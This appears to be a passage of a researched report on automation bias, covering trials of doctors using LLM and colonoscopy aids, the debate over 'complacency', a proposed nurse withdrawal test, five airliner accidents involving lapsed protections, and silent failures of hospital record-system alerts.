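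Researchers have since tested doctors who use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomized trial with ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial. All the doctors had received training in AI and could choose whether to use the model. The group given recommendations that included errors diagnosed less accurately than the group given error-free ones.

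That comparison does not measure the harm from relying on the model, because the other group had correct help. The choice of comparison can greatly change the result. Lyell and colleagues reported a gap of 28.7 percentage points in missed errors, but they would have reported 69.5 if they had compared wrong alerts only with correct ones. To find out whether doctors would be better off without the model, a trial needs a group that works without it.

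*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, randomized 72 AI-trained doctors working through six written cases to test whether a prompt could make them examine doubtful advice more closely. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, another 2026 trial, used live, spoken consultations in which the software made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient. It also reports a sign of overreliance. The setting matters because a doctor can reread a written case, but a wrong suggestion early in a consultation may change which questions the doctor asks.

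### Colonoscopists on the days without AI

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors during months of ordinary work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, whether the software was on depended on the date of the examination.

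The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards on days when it was off. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

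These doctors could see that the software was off, so people may perform worse than they did before they had an aid even when they know it has been withdrawn. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work with Budzyń, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that overreliance was part of the cause.

The study was observational, and all four centres introduced the software. With no comparison group of doctors who carried on as before, the study cannot show how detection rates would have changed anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists general trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the kinds of patients as possible explanations for the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused it.

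Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it, since men are more likely to have adenomas. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. They could not adjust fully for why patients came, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of them.

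It is also unclear how much harm the missed growths would have done. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed. Doctors found cancer in six examinations before the software arrived and eight after. The additional misses may have been mostly small growths, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate change in the serious ones.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in how often doctors found polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall, after they lost their detection software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 28.3%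 of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after they lost it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the effect may fade after people stop using the aid. The results may also differ because the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied much on the software, which did not raise their detection rate even while it was on. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps under 5 mm, so it would not have shown a decline in detecting them. Among the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ran from 24% lower odds to 12% higher, so a modest lasting decline remains possible.

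The Polish study describes its result as a risk of "deskilling", but the doctors may instead have searched less thoroughly. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and were unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when detection software was on. If the Polish doctors picked up a similar habit, they could have kept it in the examinations without the software. Neither colonoscopy study recorded eye movements, so this is a guess.

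### The dispute over complacency

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), objected to a common explanation for all these misses, that operators grow complacent. They argued that the word only renames the problem. An investigator says that a crew failed to check an instrument because they were complacent, then cites the failure to check as evidence of complacency. Investigators can apply the label after any accident, and no evidence could prove it wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to break such broad terms down into specific things they can observe.

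Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had raised a different objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000). We can't call an operator complacent without knowing how often they should have checked. Operators can't watch everything at once, so how often they should look at a display depends on how often things go wrong there, how serious a miss would be, and what else needs their attention.

An operator who divides attention perfectly will therefore still miss things. Consider the gauges in Skitka's experiment, which stayed in the red zone for ten seconds. Suppose that a student's other tasks made it best to glance at each gauge once every 20 seconds. For a brief glance and an event that can begin at any moment:

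chance of noticing the event = how long it lasts ÷ time between glances = 10 ÷ 20 = 50%

This student would miss half the events despite doing nothing wrong. A colleague who looked only once every 40 seconds would be checking too rarely, but might by luck catch the only event that occurred. Researchers therefore can't judge from misses alone whether operators check too rarely. They have to record how often operators look, work out how often they should look, and compare the two.

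Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to Dekker and his colleagues in 2008. They defended trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (an operator's grasp of what is going on) as ideas with strong experimental support. Researchers can measure them separately from the errors they are meant to explain, and can use them to make predictions that could be wrong. The 1993 experiment is a fair example, since it might have made no difference whether the automation's reliability was steady or changing. This answers the charge of circularity fairly well, but it doesn't answer Moray and Inagaki, because an experiment can confirm a prediction about when people will miss more without showing that they looked less than they should have.

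In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of one process, centred on attention. When several tasks compete, people move their attention away from the one that automation is handling, and they do it more when nothing bad happens. They may also look at a display without fully taking in what it shows, particularly if the automation has already told them what to expect. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice and simple instructions do not prevent it.

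This account explains why participants in the 1993 study did well when monitoring was their only task. It is also consistent with Skitka's students depending on a monitor they doubted, because people's attention can drift from a gauge even if they don't believe the monitor is perfect. Lyell and colleagues describe further experiments in which people followed a wrong recommendation after calling up all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Their own results are harder to reconcile with the account, since extra interruptions did not increase their students' reliance on the alerts.

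Neither Skitka's experiment nor the 1993 experiment meets Moray and Inagaki's test, because both measured what people missed, not how often they looked. Mosier and colleagues examined whether pilots double-checked, but did not compare their checking with a calculated ideal. Lyell and colleagues gave their students a rule to check every alert against the reference, but their published error rates do not show who followed it. The colonoscopy studies counted growths and had no standard for how thoroughly a doctor should search.

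Work by Bahner, Manzey and colleagues (2008) comes closest. Their participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers compared the readings participants checked before accepting a diagnosis with those required to confirm it. Participants often checked too little by this standard, and those who accepted a false diagnosis had checked least. But the standard was a complete check every time, which might take more time than it is worth in a busy control room. Moray and Inagaki could therefore still ask whether the participants were wrong to skip some of it.

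What an organisation should change depends on why operators miss the failure. If staff check less than they should, it can alter their habits or make checking quicker. If they already check as often as their work allows, telling them to be more vigilant will achieve nothing, and they need a better alarm or less to do. If they look straight at the error and don't notice it, more checks of the same kind probably won't help.

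### A withdrawal test for an organisation's own staff

A hospital or airline can run a version of these experiments in a simulator or on a training copy of its software. It should never switch off a protection for this purpose while treating a real patient or operating a real flight. The steps below use an infusion pump as an example.

1. Write a set of realistic cases, a few of which contain one clear error that the pump would normally block, such as a tenfold dose. Ask a pharmacist who is not running the test to confirm that the errors are beyond dispute and the other cases are free of them.
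2. Prepare each error case in three versions. In one, the pump blocks the error. In another, it silently accepts it. In the last, the dose check is off and the nurse knows it. Draw lots to decide who sees which case in which version, and in what order. Leave false alarms out of the silent version, so that the test measures only the effect of the missing block.
3. Give nurses the interruptions and side tasks that they have on the ward. Let the pump work correctly for at least half an hour before it fails, since the effect in the 1993 experiment took about 20 minutes to appear.
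4. Use one silent failure per person. Anyone who notices it will be on guard afterwards, and later failures will then show how people behave when they are suspicious.
5. Tell nurses that they are testing a system that may have faults, and otherwise tell them only what they would hear in normal training. Explain the hidden failure afterwards. Keep individual results away from managers, or staff will perform for the test.
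6. Before the test, have experienced nurses agree on which checks each case requires and confirm that there is time for them at the normal pace of work. During the test, record which checks each nurse makes, using screen logs, video or an eye tracker. This provides a workable version of the standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for.
7. Subtract the share of errors that nurses missed when they knew the check was off from the share they missed when it failed silently. The difference is the cost of relying on the check without knowing that it has gone.
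8. Run the same cases, with the check openly off, on nurses in a unit that has never had the pumps. If the regular users miss more than these nurses do, they may have lost skill or the habit of checking, as the Polish doctors may have done. Compare nurses with similar experience, or test the same unit before the pumps arrive and again some months later.

The number of participants limits how much the result can show. If each nurse faces one error in the silent version and one with the check openly off, the standard error of the difference is:

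√[(b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n]

Here n is the number of nurses, b is the share who miss only the error in the silent version, and c is the share who miss only the error in the version with the check openly off. Suppose b is 30% and c is 10%, so relying on the check raises the miss rate by 20 percentage points. With 40 nurses, the 95% confidence interval extends about 19 points either side, which barely excludes zero. With 120 nurses, it extends about 11 points. A small hospital could pool its results with others that use the same pump and cases.

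The recorded checks help explain the misses. A nurse who never opened the doctor's order needs a reason, or more time, to open it, while one who opened it and still started the wrong dose may need a screen that shows the ordered and programmed doses side by side. Experiencing a failure is a form of training and may change how nurses work, so the organisation should use different nurses when it repeats the silent failure.

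## How aircraft protections have lapsed and what crews did

Researchers can withdraw an aid in a simulator and hold everything else constant. Accident investigators, often with no surviving crew to interview, must reconstruct events in which surprise, weak training, confusing displays and reliance on a protection may all have played a part. The flight recorder does show what the pilots did with the controls, though, and some actions make sense only if the pilot expected a protection to work. A pilot who calmly lets the speed fall to the stall, for example, is relying on the computers to prevent it. Yanking the stick back in confusion is weaker evidence of reliance, because the pilot may not be thinking about the computers at all.

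### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier, and two copilots were at the controls. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, gives the sequence of events to the second.

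At 2:10:05 the measured speeds became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight computers changed from normal law to alternate law, in which they no longer prevented a stall. Messages on the central screen announced the lapse, and 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot who was not flying said that they had lost the speeds, then "alternate law protections".

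One copilot had already begun to pull back on the stick, and within ten seconds he had raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees to 11. He was also moving the stick rapidly from side to side, almost to its stops, to control a roll. The other copilot saw that they were climbing and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled the stick back again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then fell. After 54 seconds the warning stopped because the measured speeds had dropped below the range the computers accept. By then the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees and the aircraft was losing about 10,000 feet a minute. Roughly half a minute later the pilot correctly pushed the stick forward, but the speeds became valid again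 and the warning came back. Anyone who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that pulling helped and pushing made matters worse. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

The response to the stall warning looks like a habit from the protected aircraft, because in normal law a pilot should use full thrust and pull the stick back to avoid hitting a hillside. But the first pull came within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, in level cruise, when even a pilot who trusted the protection completely had no reason to pull up. Its suddenness, like the violent roll inputs, suggests startle.

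The BEA did not name reliance on the protection in the chain of events that led to the accident. It named inappropriate control inputs, a crew who did not connect the lost speeds with the procedure for that failure, and their failure to recognise the stall. The BEA's reasons for that last failure, which the pilots' forum thread *Korean, Asiana, and the TPAC JV* reproduces, come closer to reliance. One is the difficulty of understanding what alternate law without angle-of-attack protection implies. The others are:

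- little experience of stalls in training
- brief early warnings that the crew could have taken for false alarms
- the loss of the limit speeds from the display
- possible confusion with flying too fast, which can also make an aircraft shake
- guidance bars that may have made the crew's actions look correct.

A pilot who does not understand that the aircraft can stall in alternate law will act much like one who is relying on normal law to prevent a stall, and investigators cannot tell the two apart from flight recorder data.

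All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season, but the courses that qualified both copilots to fly the A320 had not included that exercise. The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 16 landings, or one every 23 hours, so he had probably done little flying by hand. Startle best explains how the crew got into the stall, and limited training combined with misleading displays best explains why they never diagnosed it. Flying's *The Final Chapter* also interprets the BEA's findings as mainly about crew training and expectations.

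### Indonesia AirAsia 8501

The crew of an Indonesia AirAsia A320 removed their own protection on 28 December 2014. A cracked solder joint in the system that limits rudder movement kept triggering a fault caution. The joint had caused 23 malfunctions in the preceding year, according to DW, and it caused four more on the aircraft's last flight. The crew followed the on-screen steps for the first three.

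After the fourth fault warning, the crew used the circuit breakers to cut and restore power to two flight computers, one after the other. The official procedure was to reset the computers with switches on the overhead panel. According to the case summary *A320, en-route Karimata Strait Indonesia, 2014*, the captain had seen an engineer use the breakers for the same fault three days earlier, but with the aircraft on the ground. In flight, neither computer returned to normal operation. The autopilot and automatic thrust disengaged, and the controls changed to alternate law.

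The cockpit displayed all of this, but only after a long run of other alerts. AIN's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015) reports six master cautions before the change of control law, two of which the crew had caused by their own resets. A crew who have cleared the same nuisance alert several times may well expect the next alert to be another one.

The AirAsia aircraft's rudder moved two degrees to the left, nobody corrected it, and the aircraft banked by up to 54 degrees. AirlineGeeks' *Final Report of Air Asia Crash Leaves Questions on Pilot Ability* (2015) notes that the first officer took nine seconds to react. He then made large stick movements, including a pull that put the aircraft into a climb. The aircraft slowed and stalled, and he kept pulling. The recorder shows no stick input from the captain until the stall warning had sounded twice. The article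 adds that pilots cannot reach some circuit breakers from their seats, so one of them may have been out of position when the roll began.

The factors listed by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, include maintenance that left a repeated fault unresolved, the crew's departure from the procedure, the electrical interruption, and what the crew did afterwards, according to The Jakarta Post's *Cause Indonesia AirAsia plane crash finally revealed* (2015). The committee did not list reliance on the protection as a factor. It described the result as "inability to control the aircraft in the Alternate Law", a phrase that does not explain why the pilots could not control it.

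Startle is consistent with the nine-second delay and the force of the first response. A lack of training is consistent with what followed, and that lack may itself have come from the airline's reliance on the protections. The pilots' forum thread *Air Asia Indonesia Lost Contact from Surabaya to Singapore* quotes a passage from the committee's report about training on a "protected Airbus". The passage adds that there was no evidence the Indonesian regulator had raised the airline's failure to comply with a training requirement. If an airline leaves out recovery practice because the computers normally prevent the problem, it is relying on the protection, whether or not its pilots are. In flight recorder data, the effect of that decision would look like a pilot's lack of skill.

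### The low-speed test at Perpignan

On 27 November 2008, an A320 crashed into the Mediterranean off Perpignan while its crew waited for the protection to act. XL Airways Germany was returning the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the lease required a check flight first. Two of the airline's pilots flew it, with an Air New Zealand captain seated behind them and four other people aboard. All seven died. *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces the BEA's flight history and findings.

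The programme included slowing down until the computers intervened. The crew had good reason to expect them to intervene, since Airbus designs the protection for pilots to "stand on" in an emergency.

Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, the small vanes that line up with the airflow. Water got into two of the three. The water froze during cruise, and within about two minutes both vanes had stuck at almost the same angle, 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Because the two readings agreed, the monitoring system gave no warning. The displays still indicated normal law, but the computers were using an angle that never changed, so the protection could not trigger.

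The stuck sensors also corrupted the limits on the speed display. In steady flight, lift has to equal weight, and lift is roughly proportional to the angle of attack multiplied by the square of the speed. The speed at which the wing would reach its maximum permitted angle is therefore approximately:

limit speed = current speed × √(measured angle ÷ maximum angle)

Both angles are measured from the angle at which the wing produces no lift. On a healthy aircraft, the measured angle grows as the speed falls, so the fraction approaches one and the current speed eventually meets the limit. If the sensors stick, the fraction stays the same. At a quarter of the maximum, for instance, the display would show a limit of 80 knots at a speed of 160, and 50 knots at a speed of 100. The displayed limit falls as the aircraft slows, so the aircraft never reaches it. The BEA found this pattern at Perpignan,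 where the displayed limits were too low and moved in direct proportion to the airspeed.

The crew's only clue was a message to check the aircraft's weight. It appeared because the weight one computer estimated from the false angle of attack differed from the weight another calculated from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The crew did not notice the message, which did not mention the protection.

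Airbus' manual for such checks includes precautions in case the protection does not work. According to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, it requires the crew to stay above about 10,000 feet, to have a test engineer tell them the minimum speeds before they slow down, and to decide in advance how they will stop the test. The crew at Perpignan had no test engineer and no training for check flights. An air traffic controller had refused some of their manoeuvres because the flight plan did not cover them, so the crew fitted in the checks where they could. They began this one at about 4,000 feet, on the approach to land.

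Earlier, the New Zealand pilot had said that the captain would need to pull quite hard to reach alpha floor, the function that adds thrust automatically, and the captain had replied that he knew. When the captain now asked for speeds, the answer was "just ... to come right back to alpha floor activation". Nobody mentioned a number, which left the crew with the protection's activation as the signal to stop.

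The check programme gave a minimum speed, which was 107 knots for that weight. The aircraft slowed through it seven seconds before the third sensor, which was still working, set off the stall warning at 99 knots. The BEA found that the crew had waited for the protections while the aircraft slowed to its stall speed. Two of its investigators, David and Sartorius, wrote in *Hands across the sea* (2011) that the crew "somewhat passively, waited for the protections to trigger". Checking a system means allowing for the possibility that it is broken, but the investigators wrote that the crew were demonstrating the protection rather than checking it.

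The captain responded to the warning correctly at first, with full thrust and a push on the stick, and the aircraft regained speed. While it was slowing down, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. The computers now changed to direct law, which has no automatic trim. Unlike the earlier lapse, this one was announced, with the message "USE MAN PITCH TRIM", an instruction to move the stabiliser by hand, but none of the pilots did so. The thrust and the rising speed forced the nose up past 50 degrees even with the stick fully forward, and the aircraft stalled again. It hit the sea about a minute after the first stall warning.

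The crew's reliance on the protections best explains how they reached the stall. The BEA came close to this explanation when it attributed the accident to an improvised demonstration of protections that could not trigger because the sensors were blocked. It also blamed the low height, the workload, and the use of a programme written for test crews, and thought fatigue had probably contributed. The crew's poor understanding of the trim system best explains why they could not recover.

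Perpignan is weaker evidence about ordinary flights, because a crew testing a protection has to let the aircraft approach the limit, and airline pilots carrying passengers have no reason to. But it does show that the crew could have ended their dependence on the protection simply by agreeing to stop at 107 knots, a limit that did not come from the frozen sensors.

### Two take-off warnings that stayed silent

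An airliner needs extra lift to take off at low speed, so pilots first extend flaps and slats, movable surfaces on the back and front edges of the wings. If they forget, a take-off configuration warning should sound as they start the take-off. But the warning is silent both when the flaps and slats are set correctly and when the warning system has lost power, and a crew accelerating down the runway can't tell which is the case.

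Northwest 255, a McDonnell Douglas MD-82, took off from Detroit on 16 August 1987 with its flaps and slats retracted. It hit a light pole beyond the runway and crashed, killing 156 people, two of them on the ground. The pilots had not gone through the taxi checklist, which would have reminded them to extend the flaps. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the unit that should have warned the crew had no electrical power. It traced the interruption to a circuit breaker but could not determine how it occurred.

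The warning had apparently worked earlier that day. A pilot travelling in the cockpit's spare seat told investigators that he had heard it call "flaps, flaps" while the aircraft was taxiing at Saginaw (Flight Safety Foundation, 1989). Northwest required crews to test the warning only when they first took over an aircraft, according to AOPA's *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*. This crew had taken over theirs in Minneapolis that morning, so they were not required to test it again before leaving Detroit.

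The unit had a failure light on its front, but the light lit only when the unit detected an internal fault. Investigators recovered the unit almost undamaged, and according to an NTSB letter, the light had not been triggered. The unit was sound and the break was in its power supply, so there was no internal fault to trigger the light.

The NTSB named the missed checklist as the probable cause and the inoperative warning as a contributing factor. The manufacturer, Douglas Aircraft, objected and petitioned for a new investigation, saying that the same pilots might have deliberately disconnected a similar alarm on another MD-80 two days earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). If someone had also pulled the breaker at Detroit, at least one pilot would have known that the warning was off. The pilots' union also objected, blaming possible defects in the aircraft's flap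 and alarm systems, but investigators largely discounted this claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poor Pilot Procedure Ruled Cause of Crash Fatal to 156*.

Twenty-one years later, on 20 August 2008, the same thing happened to another MD-82. Spanair 5022 was leaving Madrid with 172 people on board when its crew noticed an unusually high reading from the outside air temperature probe and went back to have it fixed. Lacagnina (2012), summarising the official findings, writes that they taxied out again after an hour's delay, skipped important checklist items and did not extend the flaps and slats. The take-off warning did not sound.

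A stall warning activated four seconds after the aircraft left the ground. The crew did not realise that the wings were wrongly set, and their actions made the stall worse. The aircraft climbed no higher than 40 feet and hit the ground 14 seconds after take-off, according to the case summary *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008*.

According to the Aviation Safety Network, Spain's investigation commission, CIAIAC, could not reliably establish why the warning had failed. The commission's report describes both the probe's heater circuit and a relay in the system that senses whether the aircraft is on the ground. A single fault there could explain both the high temperature reading and the failed warning. If the aircraft's circuits were behaving as they do in flight, the heater would run while the aircraft was parked, raising the temperature reading, and the take-off warning would stay off because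 it is not needed in flight. The reading that sent the crew back might then have been the only visible sign that the warning was not working. This explanation is possible but has not been established. *Revisión Independiente* (2017), from the Spanish pilots' association COPAC, disputes the rigour of the official investigation, especially its account of how the crew operated the flight.

CIAIAC pointed to interruptions and poor coordination between the pilots to explain the forgotten flaps at Madrid, and the NTSB pointed to a checklist that nobody read out at Detroit. Neither authority found that the pilots skipped their checklists because they were counting on the warning. Each crew relied on it only in that they took its silence as normal, as every crew does on every take-off. Pilots could, however, have tested the warning before take-off. The manufacturer had advised airlines to do this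 before every flight after the Detroit crash, and Spanair had not followed the advice, according to Euroresidentes' *Spanair did not apply routine safety checks on warning systems*.

Whether a failed warning counts as a cause also depends on the investigators. In 1988, Delta 1141 attempted to take off with its flaps and slats wrongly set, and its warning did not sound either. Aviation Lessons Unlearned's *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned LXIV* reports that this time the NTSB made the warning's failure part of the probable cause. A count of lapses based only on official causes would include Delta 1141 and leave out Northwest 255, although the two failures were much alike.

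### Comparing the five accidents

| Accident | Kind of lapse | What the cockpit showed | What the crew did | Best explanation | Did investigators name reliance as a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Announced | Messages about alternate law; a stall warning that stopped and restarted | Pulled up from level cruise and kept pulling in the stall | Startle, then thin training and misleading displays | No |
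| AirAsia 8501 | Announced, after the crew's own reset | Repeated cautions, then autopilot off and alternate law | Reacted after nine seconds, then pulled into a stall | Startle and lack of training | No |
| Perpignan | Silent, then announced | Normal law and false speed limits; later, a message to trim by hand | Slowed to the stall while waiting for the protection; did not trim | Reliance, then poor understanding of the trim | In substance, yes |
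| Northwest 255 | Silent, unless a pilot had pulled the breaker | No warning | Missed the checklist and took off without flaps | Missed checklist | No |
| Spanair 5022 | Silent | No take-off warning; a high temperature reading that may have been related | Skipped checklist items and took off without flaps | Interruptions and poor coordination | No |

Pilots who are surprised by a stall can respond badly whatever aircraft they normally fly. The crews of Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501 pulled back on their sticks, perhaps out of a habit that envelope protection had taught them, but the Spanair crew also mishandled a stall, in an older design that never had such protection. To show that the protection makes pilots respond worse, researchers would need to compare pilots of protected and unprotected aircraft in the same simulated stall.

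An announcement that protection had been lost did not save either of the crews who lost it in cruise. On Air France 447, one pilot said aloud that the protection had lapsed while the other was already pulling the nose up, and the continuous stall warning began only 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The pilot needed to know how to hold the stick, but the message reported only a change in the computers.

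Five crashes also cannot show how often a lapse leads to a crash, because they leave out the flights that landed safely. These include the other flights the BEA studied, on which A330s and A340s temporarily lost their airspeed readings in cruise.

### The accidents that protections may have prevented

Manufacturers argue that envelope protection has prevented far more losses of control than its lapses have caused. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports a 91% fall in fatal loss-of-control accidents from the previous generation of airliners to the newest, up from the 89% the company gave in 2023. The newest generation had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, with no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the previous decade.

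The comparison already includes much of the harm from lapses. If a protected aircraft loses its protection on a passenger flight and then crashes out of control, that crash counts toward the newer generation's rate. For every 100 such accidents in the older generation, the newer one has nine over the same number of flights, including those caused by lapses. Better training, engines and instruments could account for some of the improvement, but the protection's net benefit would be zero only if they accounted for the entire difference of 91 accidents. If they account for half, the protection has still prevented many more accidents than it has caused.

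The figure leaves out some important kinds of accident. Airbus counts only revenue flights, according to the summary *Airbus Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aircraft Accidents*. The Perpignan flight was not one, so the rate omits the accident in which reliance played the clearest part. The comparison also covers only loss of control, so it would exclude an accident in which dependence on the computers led a crew to fly a working aircraft into trees.

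Differences in when the aircraft flew also complicate the comparison. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* shows a steady fall in the overall rate, and the newest aircraft have done most of their flying in the safer, more recent years. They may also belong disproportionately to airlines with more money for training and maintenance. A fairer test would compare both generations in the same years and at similar airlines.

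A decade without a fatal loss of control is still consistent with a small risk. When no accidents occur in n flights, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n. If the newer generation made 150 million flights in that decade, which is an assumption, the upper bound would be one accident in 50 million flights. A single good year is even weaker evidence about the protection. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives an overall airline industry rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, with no loss of control in flight, but those figures cover older aircraft as well as protected ones.

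Incidents offer more direct evidence, because in some of them the protection visibly acted. In April 2012 an Air France A320 with 155 people on board became too slow on final approach to Tel Aviv, and its computers added full thrust (BEA, *Deviation below manoeuvring airspeed on final, go-around, triggering of Alpha Floor protection*, 2013). Three months later, the crew of an A321 approaching Paris didn't notice their speed falling until the angle-of-attack protection triggered (BEA, *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed*, 2014). Neither aircraft was damaged.

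It is hard to know how many of these count as accidents prevented, because the crews might have watched their speed more closely in an aircraft without the protection. FlightGlobal reports that an inquiry into another slow A320 approach raised this possibility, noting that crews are used to the automatic thrust protecting their speed and, if they misunderstand it, may expect it to hold the target speed when it will not. If that expectation led a crew to let the speed fall, the automation helped create the danger that the low-speed protection then saved them from.

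The protection was more clearly successful on an A318 approaching Toulon in December 2019, because the trouble did not begin with a crew letting the speed fall. The aircraft was above its normal approach path when the autopilot locked on to a false radio signal and pulled the nose up to 30 degrees. BEA's *Final Report A318 (F-GUGD) vicinity Toulon-Hyeres France, 20 Dec 2019* (2021) records that the angle of attack exceeded its permitted maximum of 15 degrees by one degree for one second. The crew mishandled the recovery and the protection activated a second time, but they regained control (BEA, 2021).

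## How clinical protections have lapsed and what staff did

When an alert in a hospital's record system stops working, usually nothing happens that would prompt an investigation. The doctor sees no warning, as on most days, and a patient misses a test. Researchers can sometimes work out years later how the alert failed, but they rarely have a record of what staff expected it to do. After an aircraft crash, by contrast, investigators can use the flight recorder to see what the pilots did.

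### The thyroid alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, commonly makes the thyroid gland underactive. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore wants patients who take it to have a thyroid blood test every year. The hospital's record system, which it had developed itself, reminded doctors to order the test if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test within the past year.

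In February 2013 Adam Wright, a researcher at the hospital, was demonstrating the system's amiodarone reminder for a comparison of record software when it failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traced the fault to November 2009, when the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody had updated the reminder, which still looked for code 40. Staff corrected it the day after the demonstration, about three years and three months after the code changed.

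The fault was hard to see because it spread slowly. Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so their reminders continued. Patients who started the drug later had the new code, but no reminder was due until they had taken it for a year, so the fault had no effect for the first year. Suppose that in each later year a fifth of the patients due for reminders stopped the drug and new patients took their place. The reminder would miss about 20 patients in 100 two years after the code changed and about 40 after three, without a sudden drop in the daily totals.

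The researchers used the reminder's usual pattern before and after the fault to estimate that it should have appeared 33,293 times. It appeared 23,519 times, so about 29% of the reminders were missing. One patient can trigger the same reminder many times, so the 9,774 missing reminders correspond to a smaller number of patients. The paper gives no estimate of how many patients went without a test or were harmed.

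It also does not report what doctors took the missing reminder to mean, so any reliance on the reminder is an inference. A doctor who waited for the reminder, rather than ordering thyroid tests from habit, would have missed the new patients. Doctors had some reason to think the reminder was working because it still appeared for long-standing patients. If the hospital's records showed that doctors ordered fewer thyroid tests for patients with the new code than for similar patients with the old one, the gap would be a fair measure of how much they relied on the reminder.

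### Silent faults and noisy ones

After this discovery, the team charted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared over the years and investigated three more faults.

| Alert | How long the fault lasted | Estimated effect | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | 3 years 3 months | 9,774 alerts missing | A researcher, by chance |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | Researchers, from the charts |
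| All reminders, after a software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Many users, immediately |
| Aspirin and similar drugs for heart patients | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users, almost immediately |

Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. Someone had added two conditions, one about the child's gender and one about smoking, to the rule for the lead-test alert for two-year-olds, without specifying which answers should count. The software treated both conditions as false, so the alert could never appear. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer meant to edit a different rule. If so, the engineer would have tested that other rule afterwards and found nothing wrong.

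Staff were supposed to record every edit by hand, but the log contained no change to this rule since 2006. There was also an automatic log, but it was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to see what had happened. Somebody had eventually removed the two conditions, again without recording it. Lead alerts for children aged one, three and four had worked throughout, so a paediatrician would still have seen lead reminders regularly.

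The other two faults produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade that the hospital considered low-risk, reminders appeared for the wrong patients. A healthy two-month-old boy's record displayed reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol screening. In the aspirin case, a separate service that sorted drugs into classes failed after its server restarted, and began listing no drugs in the class that includes aspirin. The record system then recommended drugs from that class for heart patients who were already taking them.

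Doctors can easily spot a mistaken alert, such as one recommending a mammogram for a baby boy. But they will notice a missing alert only if they remember that it was due, in which case they have little need for it. User reports are therefore a poor way to find faults that stop alerts from appearing.

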